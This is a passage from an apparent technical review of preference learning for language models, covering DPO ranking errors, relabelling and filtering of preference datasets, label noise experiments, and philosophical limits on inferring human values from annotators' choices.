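The team's remedy is to ignore the reference model wherever it favours the rejected response, by replacing L_ref with zero in those comparisons only. In a controlled test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised ranking accuracy on evaluation comparisons from 55.9% to 60.4%, which still left almost 40% of them in the wrong order. Judges preferred the new model's responses to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time.

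A better reference model doesn't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues tried one already trained on preferences with SimPO, and it still favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training comparisons.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the response that the reference model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The penalty applies only to comparisons in which the model being trained still gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one.

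*FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach and concentrates training on comparisons that the model already orders correctly, partly because Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects the others. When Yuan and colleagues compared models' responses on AlpacaEval 2 and adjusted for length, FocalPO beat DPO in all four settings. Their own method, which focuses more on comparisons the model orders incorrectly, also beat DPO in these tests. Better responses therefore don't seem to depend on correcting more training comparisons.

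There is also some disagreement about whether DPO and RLHF aim for the same result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the condition under which the ideal RLHF model keeps a wrong order or ends in a tie:

L_ref ≤ −(true score gap) / β

In the 20-nat example, the true score gap is log(4) ≈ 1.39, so the limit is −13.9 and the condition holds. If DPO has the raters' true split, it still has the same ideal as RLHF, as Chen and colleagues showed, and both keep the wrong order. Yang and colleagues argue, however, that the two methods have fundamentally different objectives under this condition, because DPO rewards any improvement over the reference model. The methods can differ when each comparison has a single label, because DPO can then lower its loss by widening the gap indefinitely, whereas RLHF with a fixed reward model has a finite target.

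Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin large enough to guarantee that the ideal model ranks responses correctly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 28.9% to 32.6%. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose less, from 25.1% to 26.6%. Both benchmarks measure response quality, so they don't show how many rankings the margin corrected.

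DPO can also rank responses in the wrong order when the reference model has no preference among them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The language model has only one adjustable number, so raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. It can't fit all three pairs, so the pair compared most often dominates. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO gives the second response, which is the best, the highest probability, 48%. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five for each of the other pairs, it gives the second response the lowest probability, 21%.

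Ranking the training responses correctly also doesn't guarantee good output. In a counterexample from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the reference model produces only two responses, both acceptable, and all the training comparisons use its responses. A much worse third response never appears in the data, so the DPO loss doesn't penalise the model for producing it. The model can lower its loss on the two acceptable responses while shifting most of its probability to the third.

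Methods that force the model to match every label have a further drawback when labels are unreliable. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference model is right and the label is wrong, their change pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer. Ordinary DPO partly protects the reference model's ranking in such cases.

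## What the missed comparisons contain and what relabelling them does

When a reward model misses a comparison, either the model or the label may be wrong. Developers who suspect the label can delete the comparison, give it less weight, flip its label, soften the label towards 50%, or change nothing. Flipping a missed label always lowers misfit, because it changes the label to match the model. If a developer flipped every missed label in HH-RLHF, the 25% misfit would drop to zero without any change in the model's scores.

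### Labels that reward models reject

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, to audit five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, FsfairX scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one in 20% to 30% of comparisons. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer such cases. The dataset's developers made the rejected programs by inserting bugs, so most of its labels have a definite reason.

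FsfairX was trained on UltraFeedback, so its disagreement with about 25% of the labels there partly reflects its failure to fit its own training data. The match with the HH-RLHF figure may be a coincidence, because developers can build different comparisons from the same UltraFeedback ratings. According to the audit, GPT-4 also often gave both responses in UltraFeedback the same score, so which one was labelled as chosen was arbitrary.

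Rejected labels can be of very different kinds, even though the sign of the score gap is the same for all of them. The annotator who preferred "that's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice almost certainly made a mistake. Some comparisons in Code-Preference-Pairs are close to ties, because both programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments. If a programmer who prefers fewer comments labelled one of those comparisons the other way, a reward model trained on the rest of the dataset would reject that label too, although the choice was defensible.

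### How Skywork's reward models check labels

Someone has to reread the comparisons to find out how often such rejections are right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few human checks. The team at Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and filtered them in two stages.

In the first stage, annotators verified a small part of the data. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, using the annotators' decisions as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, searched for more comparisons like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process for eight rounds. This stage covered about a million comparisons.

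The second stage used no human labour. Two reward models judged the remaining comparisons:

- the "best" model, which was the most accurate one from the first stage
- the "gold" model, which had trained only on labels that people had verified

The team kept a label if the gold model agreed with it and either the best model or a panel of language models did too. They put the other comparisons in a discard pool and later tried reusing them with the labels flipped.

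People then judged random samples of kept and flipped comparisons. The table shows how often they agreed with each decision, and how often they would have agreed if other reward models had made the decisions.

| Reward model making the decision | Agreed with keeping | Agreed with flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
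| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Flipping labels is risky with an ordinary reward model. If the smaller earlier model flipped 100 labels, 57 would become right and 43 wrong, a net gain of 14. With the best and gold models together, the net gain is 84. Combining the two earlier models did not help, probably because they shared many mistakes, as Wang and colleagues' ten models did. The gold model added new information because people had verified every label it learned from.

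These rates also allow a rough estimate of how good the original labels were. The team kept 26 million comparisons and discarded 14 million. If the rates in the last row applied to all 40 million, people would have agreed with about 59% of the original labels, and with 88% after flipping. The 59% is plausible for labels made by AI, since Djuhera and colleagues cite human agreement of 59% to 68% for UltraFeedback.

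The figures provide little evidence about human mistakes, however, because Liu and colleagues put all comparisons with human labels into the first stage and none into the second. They do not report the sample size or whether the people who judged the samples had also trained under the protocol behind the gold model. If those judges had, some of the agreement would come from a shared standard.

### Deleting and flipping

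Liu and colleagues used an early version of the data to train reward models after each round of the first stage, and compared the models' average benchmark scores. They also repeated the process without human labels, using only a reward model and language models to find bad comparisons. The table gives the scores after the eighth round.

| Treatment of rejected labels | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
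|---|---|---|
| Keep | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Delete | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Flip | 83.0 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, deleting the rejected labels raised the score by almost 7 points, and flipping them added another 4. Without guidance, flipping was hardly better than deleting, and in most of the earlier rounds it was worse. The agreement rates would lead us to expect this, since flipping helps only if the filter is usually right.

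The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million kept comparisons. Adding comparisons from the discard pool with their preference labels flipped raised the average to 88.6. The second model also had more data, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons in an earlier experiment brought no improvement.

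Relabelling improved the reward model more when annotators had guidelines and tools. The model's score rose only from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw just the conversation and the two responses, a gain smaller than the 0.6-point difference that could arise from using different subsets of the data. Guidelines for each comparison brought the score to 72.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, brought it to 74.2. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking facts and code, where a label can be wrong regardless of taste.

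Deleting comparisons had smaller effects in the audit by Djuhera and colleagues. They used DPO to train two language models on each of the five datasets, both with and without the comparisons FsfairX rejected. Removing those comparisons raised the average score on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and similar skills in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The same filter did badly when the team applied it to all five datasets pooled. A Llama model trained on the result averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 for one trained on the largest dataset, TuluDPO, unfiltered. Removing rejected labels also changes the mix of tasks, and the team got its best result (56.0) only after selecting for well-written prompts and restoring examples of underrepresented tasks.

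On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only the comparisons with the widest score gaps lowered average scores by 0.7 to 1.1 points compared with no filtering. Removing only the comparisons that FsfairX ranked opposite to their labels raised average scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

### Training on each tenth of the data

Training on rejected labels alone shows more directly what they contain. In 2024, Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training data by the score gap averaged over their ten models, divided it into ten equal groups of about 15,000 comparisons, and trained a new reward model on each group.

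| Position in the ranking | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Worse than chance |
| Next fifth | About chance |
| Top three fifths | Well above chance |

Training on the top tenth of comparisons did not give the best model. The training loss fell quickly to almost zero, and the team concluded that the model had learned surface patterns. Softening the labels in this group slowed the fall in loss and significantly improved accuracy.

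Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth turned harmful data into useful data. Softening the labels also reduced the damage from the lowest tenth, but had almost no effect on the group between 30% and 40%, where the models rated the two responses about equally good.

Random labels would have given an accuracy of about 50%, so the lowest fifth must contain a consistent pattern that runs against the rest of the data. The sorting itself could have created that pattern. Suppose annotators choose at random on close comparisons, and the ten models favour longer responses. Half of the random choices will favour the shorter response, and the models will miss these. A new model trained only on the missed comparisons will learn to prefer short responses, although the annotators who made these choices had no such preference. It will then do worse than chance if annotators generally favour long responses.

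Zhang and colleagues, in *Two Minds Better Than One*, sorted HH-RLHF by training loss instead and got a less clear result. They trained a reward model on the half with the highest loss, used that reward model to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare the language model's responses with reference answers. The language model won 34% of comparisons and lost 20% on harmlessness, and won 20% and lost 30% on helpfulness. If most labels in this half had been reversed, we would expect the language model to lose on both. But half the dataset is much larger than the set of missed comparisons, so it probably includes many labels that the reward model had fitted correctly.

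### Softening and downweighting

Wang and colleagues softened labels according to the models' estimates of preference strength. Developers can use the annotators' own ratings instead, if the dataset records them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared several ways of using such ratings on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where annotators answered on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3.

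One method multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, with higher values for stronger preferences. Another uses soft labels, such as 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.65 for a negligible one. The team's own method learns which score gaps separate the seven answers. For example, it might put the boundary between "about equal" and "slightly better" at a gap of 0.5.

No method was consistently best. Across three base models and two datasets, downweighting scored higher than softening on RewardBench in four of six cases, by up to 10.6 percentage points, and lower in the other two. The main version of the team's method had the highest average in three of the six.

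The choice between human ratings and model estimates matters for people with unusual preferences. If a programmer strongly prefers bare code, their label keeps full weight when the developer uses the programmer's own rating, but it looks like an error and loses its influence when the developer uses the average score gap.

Zhang and colleagues delete comparisons during training instead of using a fixed list of suspect labels. They train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 80% of comparisons on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. The models exchange selections because a model that chooses its own training data tends to keep the comparisons that agree with its current mistakes, which reinforces those mistakes.

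To test this, the team randomly flipped 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and lowered the selected share to 70%. A standard reward model scored 64.4% on RewardBench, one that filtered its own data scored 67.6%, and the paired method scored 74.4%. Some of the gain came from presenting easy comparisons first, since accuracy fell by 2.1 to 2.6 points without this ordering. The paired method still can't correct a mistake that both models learn from the same labels.

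### When labels are random

Training on deliberately corrupted labels also shows how much error a reward model can tolerate. In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues replaced some of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones and used their own method to train a reward model on the result. When half the labels were random, RewardBench accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%.

The team drew each new label from all seven answers. Three of these reverse the original preference, three keep its direction, and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of all labels (0.5 × 3/7).

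| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Random labels do relatively little harm because they mostly cancel out. They move the expected split between the two responses closer to even, as label smoothing does, but the same response stays ahead unless every label is random. The model still loses accuracy because it has fewer informative labels to learn from and may memorise some of the random ones.

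Mistakes about the strength of a preference matter even less. When the team moved labels up or down by one point, which never reverses a preference, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. The highest figure came from the run where they moved every label, so differences of a few points between runs may be due to chance.

How much reversed labels reduce accuracy also depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of labels in two datasets and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.8% with HH-RLHF, but from 83.9% to 69.4% with the cleaner, carefully filtered Skywork dataset.

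Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. If an AI labeller prefers long answers even when they are wrong, its labels shift the split towards long answers, and more such data will only make the reward model more confident in that preference. This may be why human-guided filtering helped Liu and colleagues so much, since most of their 40 million labels came from AI or automatic rules.

### Whether better accuracy means the labels were wrong

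Removing labels can make a reward model more accurate even when those labels were correct, but many of these studies conclude from the improvement that the labels were wrong. In the earlier example, 60 people always prefer brief answers and 40 always prefer detailed ones. A model that has memorised all 100 labels will match 52% of fresh labels on the same comparisons (0.6² + 0.4²). If the developer deletes the 40 labels for detailed answers, the model will always choose the brief answer and match 60%.

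Deleting the labels raises accuracy by 8 percentage points, even though each one was correct for the person who gave it. If the test set contains only the majority's choices, the same deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 100%. The test then measures agreement with the majority, which the developer already used to choose which labels to delete.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with their validation data. They tested their reward models on the original labels, on new labels from GPT-4, and on the comparisons where the two agreed. Models trained with flipped or softened labels did better overall and were more stable across the three sets, but models trained on unchanged labels did better on the original validation labels.

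The team attributes the result to these models overfitting to noise. Overfitting can't fully explain it, because the models had not trained on the validation comparisons and could not have memorised their labels. If they predicted those labels better, the suspect training labels must have contained a pattern that also appears in other choices by Anthropic's annotators. The pattern could be a real preference or a common mistake among annotators, and we can't tell which from GPT-4's disagreement.

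Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. Their paired method raised accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons from 68.1% to 72.4%, so discarding labels can also improve predictions of the original annotators' choices. The two-group example shows how discarding labels could do this by preventing memorisation, even if none of the labels are wrong.

Liu and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that the result depends on the test. They trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena scored highest on a benchmark of real human preferences, at 69.4%, but averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks. The model with the best average scored 63.1% on the human preference benchmark.

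A model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons and related attempts to provoke harmful answers scored 41.9% on the human preference benchmark, worse than chance. The annotators had been asked which response was less harmful, so choosing a refusal over a useful answer was often correct. A developer who applied the same reasoning here as to the lowest fifth of HH-RLHF would still flip all these labels.

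Tests with checkable answers are less circular, because whether a sum or a program is correct doesn't depend on what the majority prefers. The gains of 0.5 to 1.5 points that Djuhera and colleagues found on such tests are therefore better evidence that some of the removed labels were bad. They provide no evidence about labels that depend on taste, such as those on tone or length.

Independent human judgements would help most, but few of these studies collected them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to recheck labels, and Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model. Zhang and colleagues inspected some comparisons with unstable losses and found a number in which people struggle to tell the responses apart, but did not report how many. Only Liu and colleagues measured how often people agreed with decisions to keep or flip a label.

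Even that check asked new people for their opinion, so it could not distinguish an annotator's slip from a minority preference. To tell the two apart in a dataset such as HH-RLHF, developers would need to show the missed comparisons to the original annotators again, without their earlier answers. If an annotator reverses a label, it is a good candidate for flipping. If the annotator repeats the choice, flipping it replaces that person's preference with someone else's, unless the choice rests on a factual error.

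## What missed comparisons can reveal about human values

The comparisons a reward model misses can reflect careless clicks, arbitrary picks, unpopular opinions, or judgements better informed than the majority's. These have very different implications for what people value, but they look the same in the training data.

### Four readings of one choice

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to help their 80-year-old father sleep. One response suggests regular hours and more daylight. The other is longer and warmer, gives the same advice, and adds that an over-the-counter antihistamine can help. The annotator chooses the short response. After training, the reward model scores it 2 points below the long one.

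| Reading | What it implies about values | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator meant to choose the long response | The annotator shares the majority's preference | The annotator chooses the long response when asked again |
| The annotator had no preference and picked one | The choice says nothing about values | Repeated choices split about evenly, or follow the order on the screen |
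| The annotator thinks chatbots shouldn't suggest medicines, and most people disagree | People hold different values | The annotator applies the same rule to other prompts, and other people understand the rule but still reject it |
| The annotator knows that these antihistamines can leave older people confused | The annotator shares the majority's values but knows more | Other people change their choice when they learn about the risk, or doctors make the same choice unprompted |

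Only the third reading involves a disagreement about values. In the first and fourth, the annotator wants the same things as everyone else, but a developer should flip the label in the first and keep it in the fourth.

Asking the annotator again helps distinguish some of these readings. Suppose all four start out equally likely, and the annotator would choose the short response again 5% of the time if the first choice was a slip, 50% if there was no preference, and 95% under the other two readings. If the annotator does choose it again, without remembering the first answer, the probabilities change as follows.

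| Reading | At the start | After one repeat | After two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 25% | 2% | 0.1% |
| No preference | 25% | 20% | 12% |
| Unpopular standard | 25% | 39% | 44% |
| Better information | 25% | 39% | 44% |

Repeating the comparison more times would never distinguish between the last two readings. More labels from other people wouldn't either, because both readings predict that most people will choose the long response. Asking for the annotator's reason would help, although people sometimes invent reasons afterwards. Developers could show the reason to other annotators and see who changes their choice. They would also need to show a false reason to a comparable group, since some people will go along with any confident explanation.

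### Why more choices don't settle it

No number of choices is enough to reveal what a person wants unless we add further assumptions, even though someone who slips once will usually choose correctly elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and it holds even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

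Their argument divides the causes of behaviour into two parts. The reward function is what the person wants, and the planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

We can observe only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the person wanted. Three simple explanations always fit:

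- The person wants exactly what they choose and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option.
- The person wants nothing in particular and acts out of habit.

If an annotator always chooses short responses, these explanations predict the same choice in every future comparison, so no amount of further data can distinguish them.

Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the person's wants and the planner adds only a short instruction to that program, so "wants the opposite and always gets it wrong" is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

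They also argue that the three explanations above are simpler than any realistic one, which would have to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation. Program lengths also depend on the programming language.

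Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, or assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these, since they often agree, though not always, about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

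Developers of reward models already make a normative assumption by using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people are more likely to choose the response they value more. This rules out someone who always chooses the worse response, so the theorem doesn't make reward modelling hopeless. However, the model also treats every departure from the shared scores as random error, so we can't use it to decide what a missed comparison means.

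### Close differences and hidden differences

Xing reached a similar conclusion about comparisons in particular. In the attention model described earlier, the log odds of a choice equal a default plus attention times the difference in value. If 60% of people choose response A over response B, the log odds are 0.41, and all three explanations in the table fit this result exactly.

| Explanation | Default | Attention | Value of A minus value of B |
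|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and people can see that it is | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| B is better, but A has a more familiar format | 0.91 | 0.5 | −1 |

Xing proved that we can choose any values and any levels of attention and still find defaults that reproduce the observed choices. More choices of the same kind or a larger reward model therefore won't help us identify the values. If we assume there are no defaults, the majority always favours the better response, but we still can't tell how much better it is.

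A comparison can be hard for two reasons, which Xing calls "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". In a close comparison, the responses are about equally good. In a hidden one, the difference may be large, but people need time or knowledge to see it. Annotators may split almost evenly in both cases.

In the sleep example, the risk to the father is a hidden difference. If most annotators don't know about it, they may choose the long response for its warmth. The one annotator who does know then looks like an exception, and the reward model misses the most informative label. Xing's theory shows that this can happen, but not how often.

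Hidden differences also require many more labels. Xing calculated the minimum number needed to identify the better response when there are no defaults and the level of attention is known:

number of labels ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (g × tanh(g/2))

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of error, g is attention times the difference in value, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With α at 5% and g at 1, at least 4 labels are needed. If attention falls to a tenth of its original level, the minimum rises to 325. If people can't see the difference at all, no number of labels is enough.

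This also complicates the choice of which comparisons to label. If people split evenly because they can't see the difference, another label will be as random as the earlier ones, yet researchers often treat an even split as a sign that another label would be especially informative.

### What extra assumptions and measurements can add

These results apply to choices on their own, so one reply is to add a plausible assumption about how people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Under this assumption, a person is very unlikely to choose against their own wishes every time, and a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what they want than a quick one. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought they would be extremely difficult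 to apply.

Another reply is to measure something besides the choice. People often decide faster when they feel strongly, and Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate the strength of preferences. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. If v is the difference in value between the responses and b is the threshold, then:

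P(choose the first response) = σ(2bv)

average decision time = b × tanh(bv) / v

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The second adds information about how strong the preference is. With a threshold of 1, a choice takes 0.76 units of time on average when the difference is 1, and 0.33 when it is 3.

In the college admissions example, students who badly needed information about the Pell Grant would choose it quickly, while those who found it mildly annoying would take longer to reject it. Echenique and colleagues proved that weighting choices by response time can recover the population's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a model to people it wasn't trained on, but its method assumes several annotators share the same values.

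Some experimental evidence supports the link between response time and strength of preference. Xing reanalysed an experiment on judging angles in which people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits.

Echenique and colleagues' method is harder to apply to comparisons of chatbot responses. They tested it on simulated data and on choices between rewards at different times, and they note that standard preference datasets don't record how long people took to choose. Long responses also take longer to read, so a slow choice doesn't necessarily mean a weak preference. The basic method assumes that everyone has the same threshold for deciding, so a cautious person would seem to have weaker preferences than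 a hasty one.

A more serious limitation is that response time can show how strongly people feel but not whether they have overlooked something. An annotator who doesn't know about the antihistamine may choose the long response quickly and confidently. Response times may also fail to distinguish responses that are about equally good from responses whose differences the annotator can't see, because people may hesitate just as long in both cases.

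A more direct test for hidden differences is to give annotators more time, a search engine or expert help. In the second row of the table above, raising attention from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the share who choose A from 60% to 89%. In the first row, where people already see the difference clearly, extra help should change little. Any help would have to be evidence, because annotators might copy an expert's verdict. Xing lists evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance as subjects for future experiments.

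### Values that don't fit on one scale

In the cases so far, either one response was better than the other or the two were equally good. Many philosophers think there are also cases where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable and gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

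The main argument for incommensurability is the small-improvement test. Suppose a user asks for comments on their first novel. Response A is frank, response B is encouraging, and A+ is the same as A with a typo corrected. The argument runs as follows:

1. Neither A nor B is better.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, so they are not equally good.

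No set of scores can represent these judgements. If "neither is better" means equal scores, then A and B have the same score, and so do A+ and B. A+ and A must then also have the same score, but A+ is better.

In practice, annotators usually have to pick one. Suppose they split evenly whenever B is involved, and 95% choose A+ over A. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model makes these predictions:

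| Pair | Share who choose the first response | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ and B | 50% | 66% |
| B and A | 50% | 66% |

The model underestimates the obvious improvement and predicts preferences involving B that people don't have. However, it misses 35% of the labels, and any model would miss at least that many because the labels are split. Incommensurable values can therefore distort a reward model's scores without making it fit the labels any worse.

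The even split between A+ and B is evidence that A and B aren't equally good, because an equally good B should lose to A+ almost as often as A does. But the split doesn't prove that A and B are incommensurable, because Xing's attention model could produce the same percentages if people easily notice a typo but find it hard to compare frankness with encouragement.

Philosophers disagree about these cases even when nobody has overlooked anything. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative and describes three common views:

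- One of them was more creative, or they were equally creative, but we may be unable to find out which.
- Neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative, so no comparison is possible.
- "More creative" is a vague term, like "bald", and this is a borderline case.

Chang rejects all three and argues that the two artists are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In support, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. A small difference in creativity shouldn't make a sculptor impossible to compare with him, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

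This resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time, where each step seems harmless but the conclusion is false. Chang acknowledges this but argues that her cases are not borderline. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish things that are impossible to compare from things whose comparison is vague.

The dispute matters for reward models because it affects whether more evidence could settle a comparison. If we don't know which response is better, experts might find out, and a single score could represent the answer. If the responses are on a par, impossible to compare, or a borderline case, further labels won't establish that either is better, and a large score gap would be misleading.

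Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a single utility score can only approximate human preferences. One of their examples is a choice between a democratic country where a person risks poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. They suggest giving each option several scores or a range of scores, so that a model can leave some pairs unranked.

Current data collection usually doesn't let annotators say that two responses are impossible to compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing people to choose makes current alignment methods "flawed from the start". Adding an "impossible to compare" button may not be enough, though. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang points out that annotators would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, which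 takes careful conceptual work. A small group of trained experts could make these distinctions but wouldn't represent the public.

Kangyu Wang suggests using several reward models that weigh the same values slightly differently. The system would treat a response as better if every model scored it higher, and treat the choice as hard if the models ranked the responses differently. He presents this as a concept and doesn't test it. The ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF wouldn't serve this purpose, because the reported difference between them was the order of their training data, not how they weighed values.

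### Whether a better fit means better values

A reward model could fit every training comparison and still be a poor guide to human values. It might have memorised annotators' mistakes or learned their shared bias towards familiar formats. Lambert and colleagues describe reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of human values. They also mention economists who think preferences are very hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a novelist may choose flattering comments while wishing they cared more about honest criticism.

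Researchers often skip over this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of the papers don't define values and rely on preferences instead. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists as an open question whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal.

The case for treating misses as noise is partly that a developer with tens of thousands of missed comparisons can't interview every annotator. If most of the misses are slips or arbitrary picks, deleting them all may do more good than harm, because the reward model can no longer memorise them. The case is strongest where a label contradicts a fact that anyone can check, and the earlier relabelling results support deletion mainly for such tasks.

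The opposing argument is that deleting the comparisons a reward model misses disproportionately removes the choices of people with unusual standards, even when those people were careful and consistent. The model learns mostly from the majority, so its predictions will tend to contradict their choices more often than other people's.

The majority's choice may also be worse for people overall, as it could be in the college admissions example. Echenique and colleagues treat average benefit as the right goal, which assumes we can compare how strong different people's preferences are. Someone who rejects that assumption could still object to the majority's choice on the grounds that the minority deserves a say.

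Keeping the minority's labels would give the minority little influence, because a reward model with a single score for each response would still rank the majority's choice first. Deleting those labels would destroy evidence that people disagreed. It would also make the model overconfident, because nothing in the remaining labels would limit the gap between the scores. The minority's choice loses in both cases because the developer decided to use one ranking for everyone.

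Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a different goal, in which AI systems follow standards suited to their role that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A standard for medical advice might require a warning about the antihistamine, no matter how many annotators preferred the response without one. Kangyu Wang replies that agreed standards can also produce hard choices. A standard that requires an assistant to be both frank and kind, for instance, wouldn't determine how it should comment on the novel.

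Much of this dispute depends on how people explain the annotator's choice. Deletion seems sensible if the annotator made a mistake and unfair if the annotator held an unpopular standard. If the annotator knew something that others didn't, deletion also harms the majority. People who chose the long response about sleep would presumably still want to know that the tablets could leave their father confused.
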